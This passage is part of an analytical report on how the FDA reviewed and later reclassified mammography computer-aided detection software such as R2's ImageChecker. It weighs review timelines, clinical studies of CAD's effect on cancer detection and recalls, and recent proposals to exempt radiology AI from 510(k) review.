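| Supplement | Change | Track | Received | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S002 | New detection software: significantly fewer extraneous marks, modestly better at finding masses | 180-day | 1 Oct 1998 | 16 Jan 1999 | 107 |
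| S004 | Circles around correlated mass marks | 180-day | 21 June 1999 | 2 Sept 1999 | 73 |
| S005 | Canon 300 film digitiser as an option | Real-time | 8 Sept 1999 | 5 Oct 1999 | 27 |
| S006 | New detection software: better at finding masses, fewer extraneous marks | 180-day | 14 Jan 2000 | 17 Apr 2000 | 94 |
| S011 | Use with images from GE's Senographe 2000 digital system | 180-day | 28 Sept 2001 | 13 Nov 2001 | 46 |
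| S013 | SmartView, a more detailed view of the area under a mark | Real-time | 19 Feb 2002 | 24 Apr 2002 | 64 |
| S015 | New factory in Sunnyvale, California | 180-day | 22 Oct 2002 | 4 Mar 2003 | 133 |
| S021 | Use with images from Siemens' Novation digital system | Real-time | 19 Nov 2004 | 5 Jan 2005 | 47 |

The FDA decided all eight within 180 days, taking 74 days on average. These are calendar days, so they may include time the agency spent waiting for R2 to answer questions.

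R2 applied to change the detection software 97 days after the original approval, so it had probably been working on the new version while the FDA was still reviewing the old one. The FDA approved the new software 204 days after the original, and the next version 457 days after that. Over those 22 months, new detection software from R2 was awaiting a decision for 201 days, or 30% of the time. The FDA approved the first update 25 days before it approved the protocol for R2's required post-approval study, which was early enough to complicate the study.

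The names of the review tracks did not reliably indicate how long a review would take. The FDA reviewed the software's use with images from GE's digital machine in 46 days on the 180-day track, and with images from Siemens' machine in 47 days on the real-time track. The longest review, for the Sunnyvale factory, took 26 days more than the slower of the two algorithm changes. According to its description of the process, the FDA may inspect a new site before approving it, which may explain the difference, since an algorithm change does not require a visit.

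Several of the supplements were for new equipment. Diagnostic Imaging reported at the time that R2's 1998 approval did not cover digital mammograms, and each maker's machine then needed its own review. AuntMinnie's *R2 gets FDA OK for use with Hologic FFDM* (2004) reported the approval of a version customised for Hologic's Selenia system. One planned combination required applications from two companies. The Gray Sheet's *Fischer, R2 PMA Supplements Aimed At SenoScan/ImageChecker Combo* reported that Fischer Imaging was preparing a supplement for its digital mammography system and R2 was preparing another for the CAD software.

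This was slow, but it addressed the 1996 workshop's warning about unfamiliar sensors. The FDA treated a new source of images as a change to the device, even when R2 might have needed to change little of the code. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD enters digital mammography* reported that in 2001 the agency also extended ImageChecker's approval from screening to diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order when a woman has a symptom or a suspicious screening result.

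### Comparing the old version with the new

When R2 submitted new detection software, the FDA had an approved version to compare it with, which it had lacked in 1997. R2 could run both programs on the same stored cases and count the cancers each one marked and its false marks. Because both programs were locked, any difference in their marks came from the change in software.

The comparison works best case by case. Suppose the old version marks 80 of 100 stored cancers and the new one marks 84. The new version may have marked the same 80 and four others, or it may have missed ten of the 80 and marked 14 others. Missing those ten may be acceptable, but a reviewer who sees only the totals would not know about them and could not weigh them.

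R2 also had to run both versions on the same digital images, because differences between scans, like those in MammoReader's tests, would have made the comparison less reliable. When R2 added the Canon digitiser, it could scan the original films again on the new machine. It could not do that for GE's or Siemens' digital systems. Matching images existed only if a woman had been imaged on both kinds of equipment, so R2 needed images of cancers from patients examined on the new systems.

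Version 2.2 is the only update whose test is described in any detail. It was almost certainly the software in S006, since R2 applied for a new benefit claim two weeks after filing S006, and the FDA later linked that claim to version 2.2. R2 reused its 1998 trial data to test it. Diagnostic Imaging reported that it marked 98% of microcalcifications and 86% of masses, and R2's marketing manager, Sangeeta Gupte, said it made 20% fewer marks overall.

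Finding more masses with fewer marks is a real improvement in the algorithm, because lowering the threshold would have increased both the masses found and the marks. At the rate of false marks that Robert Schmidt gave the 1996 workshop, a 20% cut would spare radiologists 800 to 1,600 marks for every 1,000 women.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge because Diagnostic Imaging did not report the old version's sensitivity. If R2 had used the trial cases in development, that would also have favoured the new version. R2 could have avoided this bias by testing both versions on cancers its engineers had never seen, but collecting those takes time.

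The FDA accepted each new version based on the original clinical evidence and a comparison between programs. Several small updates can together make a device considerably different from the one in the original studies. In *Real-Time Premarket Approval Application (PMA) Supplements* (2019), the FDA addresses this problem for minor changes by asking makers to assess the cumulative effect of all modifications since the original approval. Because R2 reused the 1998 cases, it could compare any later version directly with the first one.

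Outsiders can check little of these reviews because the public record describes each of ImageChecker's algorithm changes in one sentence, without a sensitivity figure or a number of cases. The FDA has since begun a pilot programme, described in *Premarket Approval (PMA) Summary Review Memos for 180-Day Design Changes*, that releases some of its reviewers' summaries.

### How many versions the FDA could review

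The arrangement was workable because R2 rarely changed its detection software, about once a year at first. After version 2.2, R2 told Diagnostic Imaging that it had taken sensitivity about as far as it could and would concentrate on giving radiologists more information about each finding, which is roughly what SmartView did. R2 also controlled the whole process, since it wrote the code, held the test cases and had the legal duty to apply for changes. A hospital that retrained its own copy would have no approval to supplement, and R2 might not know about the change.

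All clinics with a given version also had the same algorithm, so one review covered every copy. Hologic, which now owns the product, says in *ImageChecker® CAD Computer Aided Detection* that clinics with more recent versions can choose among several sensitivity settings. Two sites may therefore see different marks on identical images, but the settings come from a fixed list, and the maker can test each one before release.

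Monthly retraining would strain the review process even if every clinic received the same model. The two algorithm reviews took 100 days on average. At that speed, a maker that filed 12 versions a year would always have three or four waiting for a decision. If the FDA rejected January's version in April, any tests of the February and March versions that had used it as the comparison would lose their value. The maker could avoid this by comparing every version with the last approved one, but clinics would still always be using a model more than three months old. The maker would also have to pay a fee for each application, which R2 did not when it filed its first algorithm changes.

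Reviewing a separate model for each hospital would be far more work for the FDA. R2 had shipped more than 400 film systems by the time ImageChecker became part of GE's digital machine. If each of 400 sites had its own model and updated it once a year, the FDA would receive 400 algorithm applications a year from one company. It had decided two in ImageChecker's first 22 months. With monthly updates it would receive 4,800 a year, and about 1,300 would be pending at any time. If each review took only 27 days, as the Canon digitiser's did, about 350 would still be pending. The FDA could reduce the work by reviewing similar models together, but it would need to know that they were similar.

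Each hospital would also need its own test cases. R2's collaborators had needed 13 facilities to collect their 427 cancers with earlier mammograms. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year finds about 30 to 60 cancers, so it would need 7 to 14 years to collect 427, even if it had an earlier mammogram for every woman. A model retrained monthly would have gone through at least 80 versions by then.

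## What CAD did in routine screening

By early 2002, R2 had settled on its 23.4% claim, and American clinics had a financial reason to buy the system regardless of how many cancers it found. Congress had ordered Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, to cover CAD. From March 2003 Medicare paid an extra $19.13 for each mammogram read with CAD, $15.82 for the equipment and $3.31 for the radiologist's work, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). A clinic that billed for 10,000 such mammograms received $191,300, more than ImageChecker's list price in 1998.

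Use of CAD rose quickly. Nafziger (2010), in *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*, reported that radiologists used CAD on about 5% of Medicare's film screening mammograms in 2001 and about 27% in 2003. According to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010), radiologists used CAD on 39% of all Medicare screening mammograms in 2004 (2.3 million of 5.7 million) and 74% in 2008 (4.3 million of 5.8 million). Digital mammography was spreading in the same years and made CAD easier to use because nobody had to scan films, but it cannot explain the rise from 2001 to 2003 because Nafziger's figures cover only film.

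By 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD, but many private insurers paid over $20. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the national cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year. Medicare has since dropped the extra fee. A Hologic billing guide for 2026 lists one Medicare rate for a screening mammogram, which includes CAD "when performed".

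### Extra cancers on a second look

The most favourable evidence came from studies that, like Second Look's trial, recorded each radiologist's decision before and after seeing the marks. Freer and Ulissey did this in 2001 with 12,860 women at a community breast centre. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the radiologists found 41 cancers unaided and 8 more after checking the marks, a gain of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which meant calling back about 150 more women, or 19 for each extra cancer found.

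CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers, including the 8 that the radiologists had missed. The 9 it left unmarked were all among the 41 that the radiologists had found, so a radiologist who relied on the software to find every cancer would have found 8 more but missed those 9.

A Mayo Clinic team used the same method on 21,349 mammograms. According to *Screening mammograms* (2006), CAD's marks raised the number of cancers found by 7.6%, from 105 to 113, and the recall rate reached 10.77%. CAD marked 86 of the 113 cancers and missed 27 that the radiologists found by themselves.

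The two gains, 7.6% and 19.5%, lie on either side of the 10% that the FDA projected in 1998. But the method cannot show a loss, because the instructions allowed radiologists to add recalls on the second look but not to cancel them. If radiologists read less carefully because they expect help, the measured gain also includes cancers they would otherwise have found themselves.

### Clinics before and after they bought CAD

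At the University of Pittsburgh, Gur's team used the records of 24 radiologists to compare 56,432 screening mammograms read without CAD and 59,139 read with it. The recall rate was 11.39% without CAD and 11.40% with it. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 women without CAD and 3.55 with it, an increase of 1.7%, with a confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 19% rise. The study did not show the 10% gain that the FDA had projected, but could not rule it out. Diagnostic Imaging reported that Gur later warned about the hazards of evaluating new technologies in this way.

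In April 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a result much less favorable to CAD in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The team used registries that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses, with data on 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities started using CAD in that period, and all seven bought ImageChecker. One member of the team, D'Orsi, held shares in R2 and was a paid adviser to it.

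After the seven facilities adopted CAD, their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 women. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, and the confidence interval for the 84.0% ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, which includes both the 80% and the 88% in the FDA's announcement. The study is therefore strong evidence that CAD led to more recalls and biopsies, but only weak evidence about how many cancers it helped to find.

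The mix of cancers found also changed. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) consists of abnormal cells that are still inside the milk ducts, and many cases would never become dangerous. The rate of DCIS found rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 women, while the rate of invasive cancer found fell from 2.98 to 2.63. Neither change was statistically significant, but the increase in DCIS as a share of all cancers found, from 28% to 37%, was. This shift is consistent with ImageChecker's strengths, since it marked microcalcifications better than masses, and microcalcifications are often the only sign of DCIS.

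The ASCO Post reported an estimate that CAD had added about $279 million to Medicare's spending over several years. Of this, $163 million went to the extra fees, $54 million to follow-up tests and procedures, and $62 million to treating DCIS.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

Lehman and colleagues used the same network of registries for a larger study of digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists read 495,818 of them with CAD and 129,807 without, and 3,159 of the women had cancer. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. With CAD they found more DCIS, 1.2 cases per 1,000 women compared with 0.9, but they did not find more invasive cancer.

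Radiologists who use CAD may differ from those who do not, so Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. The odds of detecting a cancer when one was present were about half as high with CAD (confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.29 to 0.97). Lehman and colleagues advised caution in interpreting this subgroup result. Caution is warranted because the 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the rate in the rest of the study. The difference in sensitivity therefore amounts to about 14 cancers.

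CADET II, a British trial, was the only one of the main studies to assign reading methods at random. British screening normally uses two human readers, and the trial tested whether one reader with CAD could do as well. Gilbert's team assigned 31,057 women to two readers, to one reader with CAD, or to both methods, with 28 of every 30 women in the group whose films were read both ways. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that two readers found 199 of 227 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rates were 3.4% and 3.9%, respectively. These results support CAD as a replacement for a second reader. They do not show American clinics how much CAD adds to one reader, because no group in the trial had a single reader without CAD.

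| Published | Compared with reading with CAD | Examinations with CAD | Cancers found, without and with CAD | Recall rate, without and with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Same radiologists before they saw the marks | 12,860 | 41 and 49 | 6.5% and 7.7% |
| 2004 | Same practice without CAD | 59,139 | 3.49 and 3.55 per 1,000 | 11.39% and 11.40% |
| 2007 | Same seven facilities before CAD | 31,186 | 4.15 and 4.20 per 1,000 | 10.1% and 13.2% |
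| 2008 | Two human readers of the same films | About 29,000 | 199 and 198 of 227 | 3.4% and 3.9% |
| 2015 | Other digital mammograms in the same registries | 495,818 | 4.1 and 4.1 per 1,000 | 9.1% and 8.7% |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. CAD found extra cancers when researchers compared each radiologist's reading before and after seeing its marks in the same session, but most of that gain disappeared when they compared whole readings with CAD to whole readings without it. This pattern would appear if radiologists read less carefully before seeing CAD's marks, as Paul Krieger had feared at the FDA's 1996 workshop, or if there were differences between the women, clinics or years that the researchers compared.

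Reading tests make it plausible that CAD made radiologists less careful. In a large experiment by Taplin and colleagues, cited by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call a visible mass abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. At least some of them seem to have taken a missing mark as reassurance, contrary to the instructions.

Recall is harder to explain, since Fenton's facilities called back nearly a third more women after installing CAD, while Gur's practice in Pittsburgh called back no more than before. The Pittsburgh radiologists may have ignored most of the marks, which would leave both recall and cancer detection unchanged. In Freer and Ulissey's study, radiologists rejected 97.4% of CAD's marks. Lehman and colleagues also cite a test with digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on radiologists' decisions. Ridley's *How will AI impact image interpretation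 process?* describes four Wisconsin radiologists who worked at both a practice with CAD and a hospital without it. They recalled slightly more women at the practice, but the difference was not significant.

The effect of CAD did not vary consistently with readers' experience either. In the Korean study *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2014), CAD helped trainees no more than breast specialists. Specialists' sensitivity rose from 81.1% to 84.3% with CAD, and trainees' from 75.4% to 78.0%, according to *A review of the current state of the computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) systems*. At Pittsburgh, the seven radiologists who read the most mammograms found slightly fewer cancers with CAD, 3.49 per 1,000 against 3.61, though the difference could be due to chance.

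R2 replaced ImageChecker's detection program twice during the years Fenton's team studied. The team recorded each facility's brand of CAD and the date it began using it, but not the version, so the results average over whichever versions the seven facilities were running.

### What counts as a missed cancer

Researchers also defined a missed cancer in different ways. The 1998 claim concerned cancers that were visible on a mammogram but found only at the next screening. Lehman and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed within 12 months and before the woman's next screening. They therefore counted the earlier mammogram as a correct negative when a cancer was found at the next screening.

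Suppose that a clinic finds 80 cancers in a year, that another 14 are diagnosed between screenings, and that 20 more are visible but go unnoticed until the next round. The method used in 2015 gives a sensitivity of 80 out of 94, or 85.1%. If CAD recovers 8 of the 20, the clinic finds 88 out of 102, or 86.3%. The gain, which is 8 cancers in 100 by the FDA's measure, is only about one percentage point by this method. From the second year on, it disappears because the number of cancers found each year returns to 80.

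The confidence interval in the 2015 study includes a gain in sensitivity of about one point, so the study cannot rule out the benefit that the FDA approved. Jacob Levman, an engineer at Oxford, had written to the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* about an earlier study by Fenton's team, and then reviewed how each clinical study of CAD had measured sensitivity (Levman 2013).

If CAD helps radiologists overlook fewer cancers, fewer should surface as lumps before the next screening. Lehman and colleagues instead found more of these cancers with CAD, 0.76 per 1,000 women compared with 0.62 without it, though chance could explain the difference. CAD should also find cancers at an earlier stage. The extra DCIS may be a sign of that, but it may equally mean that women were treated for something that would never have harmed them.

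### The defenders' replies

Ferris Hall, who wrote the editorial that accompanied Fenton's 2007 paper, called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening so far and found its results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. Hall also faulted the team for not assessing how long radiologists need to get used to CAD, Imaging Technology News (2007) reported. The objection was fair, because facilities in the study had used the system for 18 months on average. However, when Fenton's team excluded the first three months at each facility, the fall in specificity became slightly larger. Lehman and colleagues later excluded each radiologist's whole first year with CAD, and their results did not change.

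AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported on a 2008 study in which Gromet reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. Gromet argued that few practices could afford a second reader and that CAD gave patients a comparable benefit. The finding agrees with CADET II and suggests that a clinic's results depend on how its radiologists use the marks, which Fenton's averages would not show.

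Feig, Birdwell and other supporters put the gain in sensitivity as high as 20%. Lehman and colleagues replied that even this would mean only about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women, among 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. That is close to the ratio in MammoReader's file, but it does not prove that radiologists miss the extra cancer. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, took a middle position, expecting CAD to become more important only if its designers paid more attention to some neglected issues.

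The complaint that Fenton had tested old software weakened considerably after 2015, because the later study covered digital machines and seven more years of updates. The remaining objections to that study appear in the paper itself. Clinics may have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse. CAD might also save radiologists time searching for faint calcifications, or work better with proper training. Fenton, who agreed with the 2015 study, suggested in a commentary that better digital images might have "swamped" any effect of CAD, Pillar reported. Even so, Fenton thought insurers should stop paying for CAD.

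### A modern system in Sweden

Newer software has done better. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening with two readers or to screening supported by artificial intelligence (AI). Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers and ordinary screening found 73.8%, with a specificity of 98.5% in both groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

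The definition of sensitivity matters here too, because finding more cancers at screening raises it even if just as many appear between screenings. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 interval cancers appeared between screenings with AI and 93 without. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, and that rise is more than two thirds of the reported gain. The value of finding the extra cancers depends on how they would have progressed if undetected. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging.

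MASAI's results do not support the 1998 claims, because the software did a different job. It sorted mammograms into those that needed one reader and those that needed two before any radiologist looked at them, and then marked findings. ImageChecker was used only after the first reading and did not determine how many radiologists read a woman's films. MASAI also compared its software with reading by two radiologists, whereas most American clinics used one.

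Another Swedish trial suggests that the marks themselves have improved. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged their mammograms than if a radiologist had. Radiologists using ImageChecker had learned to expect cancer less often when the software flagged a mammogram than when a radiologist did.

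### What only use could show

Most of R2's measurements from before approval held up in routine screening. In the studies by Freer and Ulissey and by the Mayo Clinic, the software marked 82% and 76% of the cancers, respectively, not far from the 85% that Robert Schmidt quoted in 1996. A maker can measure this rate with stored films and a locked program, along with the number of false marks and how often a repeated scan changes the result.

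Premarket tests could also have given a better warning about recalls. ImageChecker's own before-and-after figures showed no increase in the recall rate, but MammoReader's trial found a rise of 3 percentage points. Fenton's team later measured a rise of 3.1 points in clinics using ImageChecker.

Reading tests are less reliable evidence of CAD's benefit. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had looked normal at the time, 31 of them from women whose cancers appeared before the next screening. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings unaided and 42.1% with CAD, and all of them recalled more women with it. But a quarter of the cases had cancer, compared with about one in 200 women a radiologist sees in a clinic, and false alarms in the test did not lead to biopsies.

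Premarket studies could not have shown how radiologists behave after a year of false marks, or whether they read less carefully once they are used to CAD. Nor could they have been large enough to measure CAD's effect on sensitivity reliably, which Fenton's team estimated would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD. MammoReader's makers had tested recall on 300 mammograms. Only records from routine screening could supply hundreds of thousands. By the time Lehman and colleagues had assembled 625,625 digital mammograms, 17 years had passed since the FDA's approval, and American radiologists were using CAD on most of the women they screened.

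## From premarket approval to 510(k) clearance

In April 2015, a few months before Lehman and colleagues published their comparison, the FDA announced that it was considering moving mammography CADe from class III to class II. It had been reviewing devices that required premarket approval to find those it now understood well enough to regulate less strictly. Nobody objected, and the FDA proposed the change on 4 June 2018 and ordered it on 22 January 2020. It took effect on 21 February 2020. A company with a new program for marking mammograms now needs 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval.

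### Guidance on testing radiologists

The FDA had started working out how to test such programs years earlier. The Radiological Devices Panel discussed CADe in March 2008 and November 2009, and on 3 July 2012 the FDA published two guidance documents. One covered 510(k) applications for the CADe programs already in class II, which looked for disease on CT scans of the colon and lungs and on chest X-rays. The other covered studies of the clinicians who use CADe, including those who read mammograms.

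The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* guidance (2022) recommends a multi-reader multi-case study. Several radiologists read the same images with and without the software, and the analysis allows for differences between radiologists and between patients. If the software is for use after a first reading, each radiologist may read a case, record an opinion and then look at the marks in the same session. If the marks are on the screen from the start, the FDA recommends two readings at least four weeks apart, so that the radiologists forget the cases.

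The four-week design can show a loss because it compares two complete readings, but the same-session design, like that of Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study, cannot.

The FDA also recommends a main measure based on the ROC curve, such as the AUC, with sensitivity and specificity (or recall rate) as secondary measures. A program could therefore succeed on its main measure while its users call back more healthy women. Makers may add cancer cases to the test set, since a trial in ordinary screening would need a very large number of women. The FDA acknowledges that the added cases will probably change how radiologists read.

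A maker can sometimes skip the reader study. In its guidance for colon and lung programs, the FDA says that running the new program and its predicate on the same cases may be enough. The new program must find more abnormalities without making more false marks, make fewer false marks without finding fewer abnormalities, or have a better free-response ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the number of false marks per case. It must also mark roughly the same places as the predicate. Usually only a company updating its own product can make this comparison, since few have access to a rival's software.

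The FDA discourages makers from testing repeatedly on the same cases, because engineers can unintentionally tune a program to them. It advises makers that do reuse cases to draw them at random from a growing collection, limit how often they use each one, log every use and show their developers only summary results. R2 tested version 2.2 of ImageChecker on its 1998 trial cases 12 years before the FDA issued this advice.

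### The case for class II

The FDA based its proposal (Federal Register, 2018) mainly on its experience with these devices. It had approved 11 of them since 1998, for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays, and they had led to three recalls and one adverse event report. In the previous ten years there had been no adverse event reports and only one recall, of a product that a company had distributed without approval. CADe for colon and lung scans, already in class II, had never had a recall. The FDA concluded that the two groups had similar safety records and should face similar controls. It also expected the 510(k) route to cost makers less and bring products to patients sooner.

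The FDA identified five risks: false marks that lead to unnecessary imaging or biopsies, missed disease, use on the wrong patients or with the wrong equipment, not following the reading instructions, and device failure. It argued that testing and labelling requirements could control all of them.

Those requirements are now in section 892.2070 of the federal regulations, which calls the devices "medical image analyzers". FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) limits the type to prescription software that directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image. It excludes software that triages patients, recommends a diagnosis or replaces a radiologist.

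Under the special controls, the maker must describe its algorithm and the algorithm's limits, specify its test methods in advance, and submit results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". The test set must include enough cases from important subgroups, such as different lesion types or imaging machines, to estimate performance in each. The label must state which patients and equipment the device suits, how radiologists should read with it and what training they need, when it may fail, and how it performed in testing.

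For a new product, this is a more direct test of benefit than R2 faced in 1998, because the maker needs results about the readers. However, the rule also lists standalone tests and side-by-side comparisons as acceptable "as applicable", and the FDA said in its proposal that comparing the product with its predicate on the same cases might be sufficient.

| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance under section 892.2070 |
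|---|---|---|
| What the FDA decides | Whether the maker's own evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Whether the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate and meets the special controls |
| Evidence of benefit | For ImageChecker, marks on old films and a projection from them | Results showing that readers improve, or in some cases a comparison with the predicate |
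| Change to the software | Supplement if the change affects safety or effectiveness | New 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| New factory | Supplement | Usually no application |
| Study after sale | Possible condition of approval | No special control requires one, but the FDA can order surveillance in certain cases |

Because of the word "significantly", makers can judge more changes for themselves. R2 had to wait 107 days for permission to release software that made fewer false marks, but a company with a clearance can release a smaller improvement immediately if it decides, and documents, that the change does not reach the threshold.

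### What became of the results from practice

By 2018 the FDA had access to the large studies of routine screening, but it made little use of them. In describing the risks of CADe, its proposal cited four papers, including Gur's Pittsburgh study and a 2013 study of Medicare patients by Fenton's team, but did not discuss what either study had found. The proposal's references omit Fenton's 2007 study and the 2015 study by Lehman and colleagues, and the final order does not mention any research from clinics.

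The omission matters because effectiveness is half of the legal test. Adverse event reports could not fill the gap, since people do not report a device for working as its label describes. Fenton's team had found 2.9 more biopsies per 1,000 women after clinics installed ImageChecker. The same increase across the 4.3 million Medicare screenings read with CAD in 2008 would have meant about 12,000 extra biopsies, almost none of which would have looked like a malfunction. Lehman and colleagues found no such rise in recalls with digital machines, so the true number may have been far smaller, but a lack of reports is equally consistent with both findings.

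The FDA responded to false marks and missed cancers by requiring proof that radiologists read more accurately with the software. Mammography CAD had already raised sensitivity in a reading test but brought little or no gain in studies of whole clinics, so such proof can be weak evidence of benefit in practice.

The FDA received two comments on the proposal. One commenter supported the change but wanted makers to collect data after sale when necessary, so that the FDA could compare performance in clinics with the results submitted for clearance. The commenter also asked for periodic retraining of clinicians and a defined process for checking that each device still worked as expected.

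The FDA refused all three requests. It considered its training and labelling requirements sufficient, and it left makers to decide how to check for changes in performance over time. It declined to require data after sale, saying it had regulated these devices for nearly 20 years without requiring postmarket studies. But R2's 1998 approval had required a post-approval study. The agency may have meant only the surveillance that it can order separately for class II devices, or only the years since 2000.

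The reclassification followed a review under an FDA programme to "Strike the Right Balance Between Premarket and Postmarket Data Collection". It made premarket review of mammography CADe lighter and added no new duty to collect data after sale.

### From a wrist fracture to a mammogram

Since February 2020, a new mammography CADe program has been able to use an older approved one as its predicate. The best-known current products, however, fall outside the CADe regulation, section 892.2070, because they both mark a spot and score how likely it is to be cancer. This combination of detection and diagnosis is called CADe/x.

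These products belong to another class II type, section 892.2090. The FDA created it in May 2018 by granting a De Novo request for OsteoDetect, a program that marks wrist fractures on X-rays. In November 2018 the agency cleared Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to mark and score suspicious areas on mammograms. Its predicate was presumably OsteoDetect, since the type was only six months old. Later versions of Transpara could cite earlier ones as predicates, up to version 1.7, which the MASAI trial used in Sweden. AuntMinnie reported in June 2025 that the FDA had issued a final order moving this kind of software from class III to class II, but the agency had already been clearing such products for years.

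A wrist program and a breast program can share an intended use because the device type broadly covers software that helps clinicians detect, locate and characterise fractures, lesions or other findings. OsteoDetect gave Transpara a legal category and a set of special controls, but the evidence about breast cancer came from ScreenPoint's own study, in which 14 radiologists read 240 mammograms with and without the software. Their average AUC was 0.87 without it and 0.89 with it.

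A program's performance could decline over a long chain of updates even if each version passed a comparison with its predicate. If the FDA accepted any version whose sensitivity was no more than 2 percentage points below its predicate's, a program that started at 85% could fall to 75% in five updates. The FDA sets a stricter standard in its colon and lung guidance, where it expects an improvement on one measure and no decline on the other. An occasional new study against unaided reading would be a stronger safeguard, because every version would have to beat the same baseline.

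### Certifying the company

Besides these routes, which all judge one product at a time, the FDA had also tried evaluating the company itself. In 2017 it picked nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Verily, for its Software Precertification pilot. The FDA planned to assess each company's practices in areas such as patient safety, product quality and cybersecurity. A company that passed would be able to launch low-risk software without review and higher-risk software after a shorter review. In return, it would monitor its products in use and share the data with the FDA.

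The pilot ended in September 2022 without producing a new route to market. The FDA reported that it could not carry out the full plan under existing law and had tested parts of it on only a few products. It concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new form of regulation, but that Congress would have to create it.

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells AI for reading medical images, tried to do something similar without Congress. US law lets anyone petition the FDA to exempt a class II device type from the 510(k) requirement. Harrison.ai filed its petition on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The company asked for a partial exemption for CADx software for lesions suspicious of cancer, medical image analyzers (the type that includes mammography CADe), CADt and CADe/x.

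Under the Federal Register (2025) notice, a maker of CADt software would have needed an earlier CADt clearance to qualify for the exemption. For the other three types, a clearance for any one of them would have been enough, so a company with clearance for a program that marked lung nodules on chest X-rays could have used the exemption to launch one that scored breast lesions. The exemption would have covered new products as well as updates to old ones. The existing special controls and quality-system rules would have stayed in force, so a maker would still have needed evidence that readers improved, but the FDA would not have checked it before sale.

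In exchange, according to comments by the American College of Radiology (2026), makers would have had to write and carry out a plan for monitoring each product after sale, let customers export its results, and include instructions in the program. They could have sold it only to sites that trained their users, and those users would have had to be able to interpret the images without the software. Makers could still have used the ordinary 510(k) route.

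If the FDA does not respond to such a petition within 180 days, the law treats the petition as granted. That period, counted from 22 October, would have ended on 20 April 2026.

### Radiologists' objections

The American College of Radiology, which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, neither supported nor opposed the petition outright. Its members doubted that one clearance showed much about a company's ability to build a different product. If the FDA granted the petition, the College wanted it to require earlier experience with the same type of device, similar technology and the same kind of imaging. It thought a clearance for software that reads flat chest X-rays should not exempt software that reads three-dimensional chest CT scans, and a clearance for a narrow program should not exempt a general-purpose model unless the model did a similar narrow task.

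The College also asked who would do the work the FDA stopped doing. Radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, and most small ones would have to rely on the maker's assurances. They would also lose the public summaries that the FDA publishes with each clearance, which are the main source of information about these products. The College proposed a public information sheet for every exempt device and required participation in an independent national registry that compares performance between sites.

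The College went further than the petition by suggesting that the FDA might drop the requirement to show improved reader performance, and rely on standalone accuracy, if only qualified image readers could use the exempt devices. The history of ImageChecker is evidence against this, since its users were qualified radiologists and its standalone accuracy did not predict how much it would help them.

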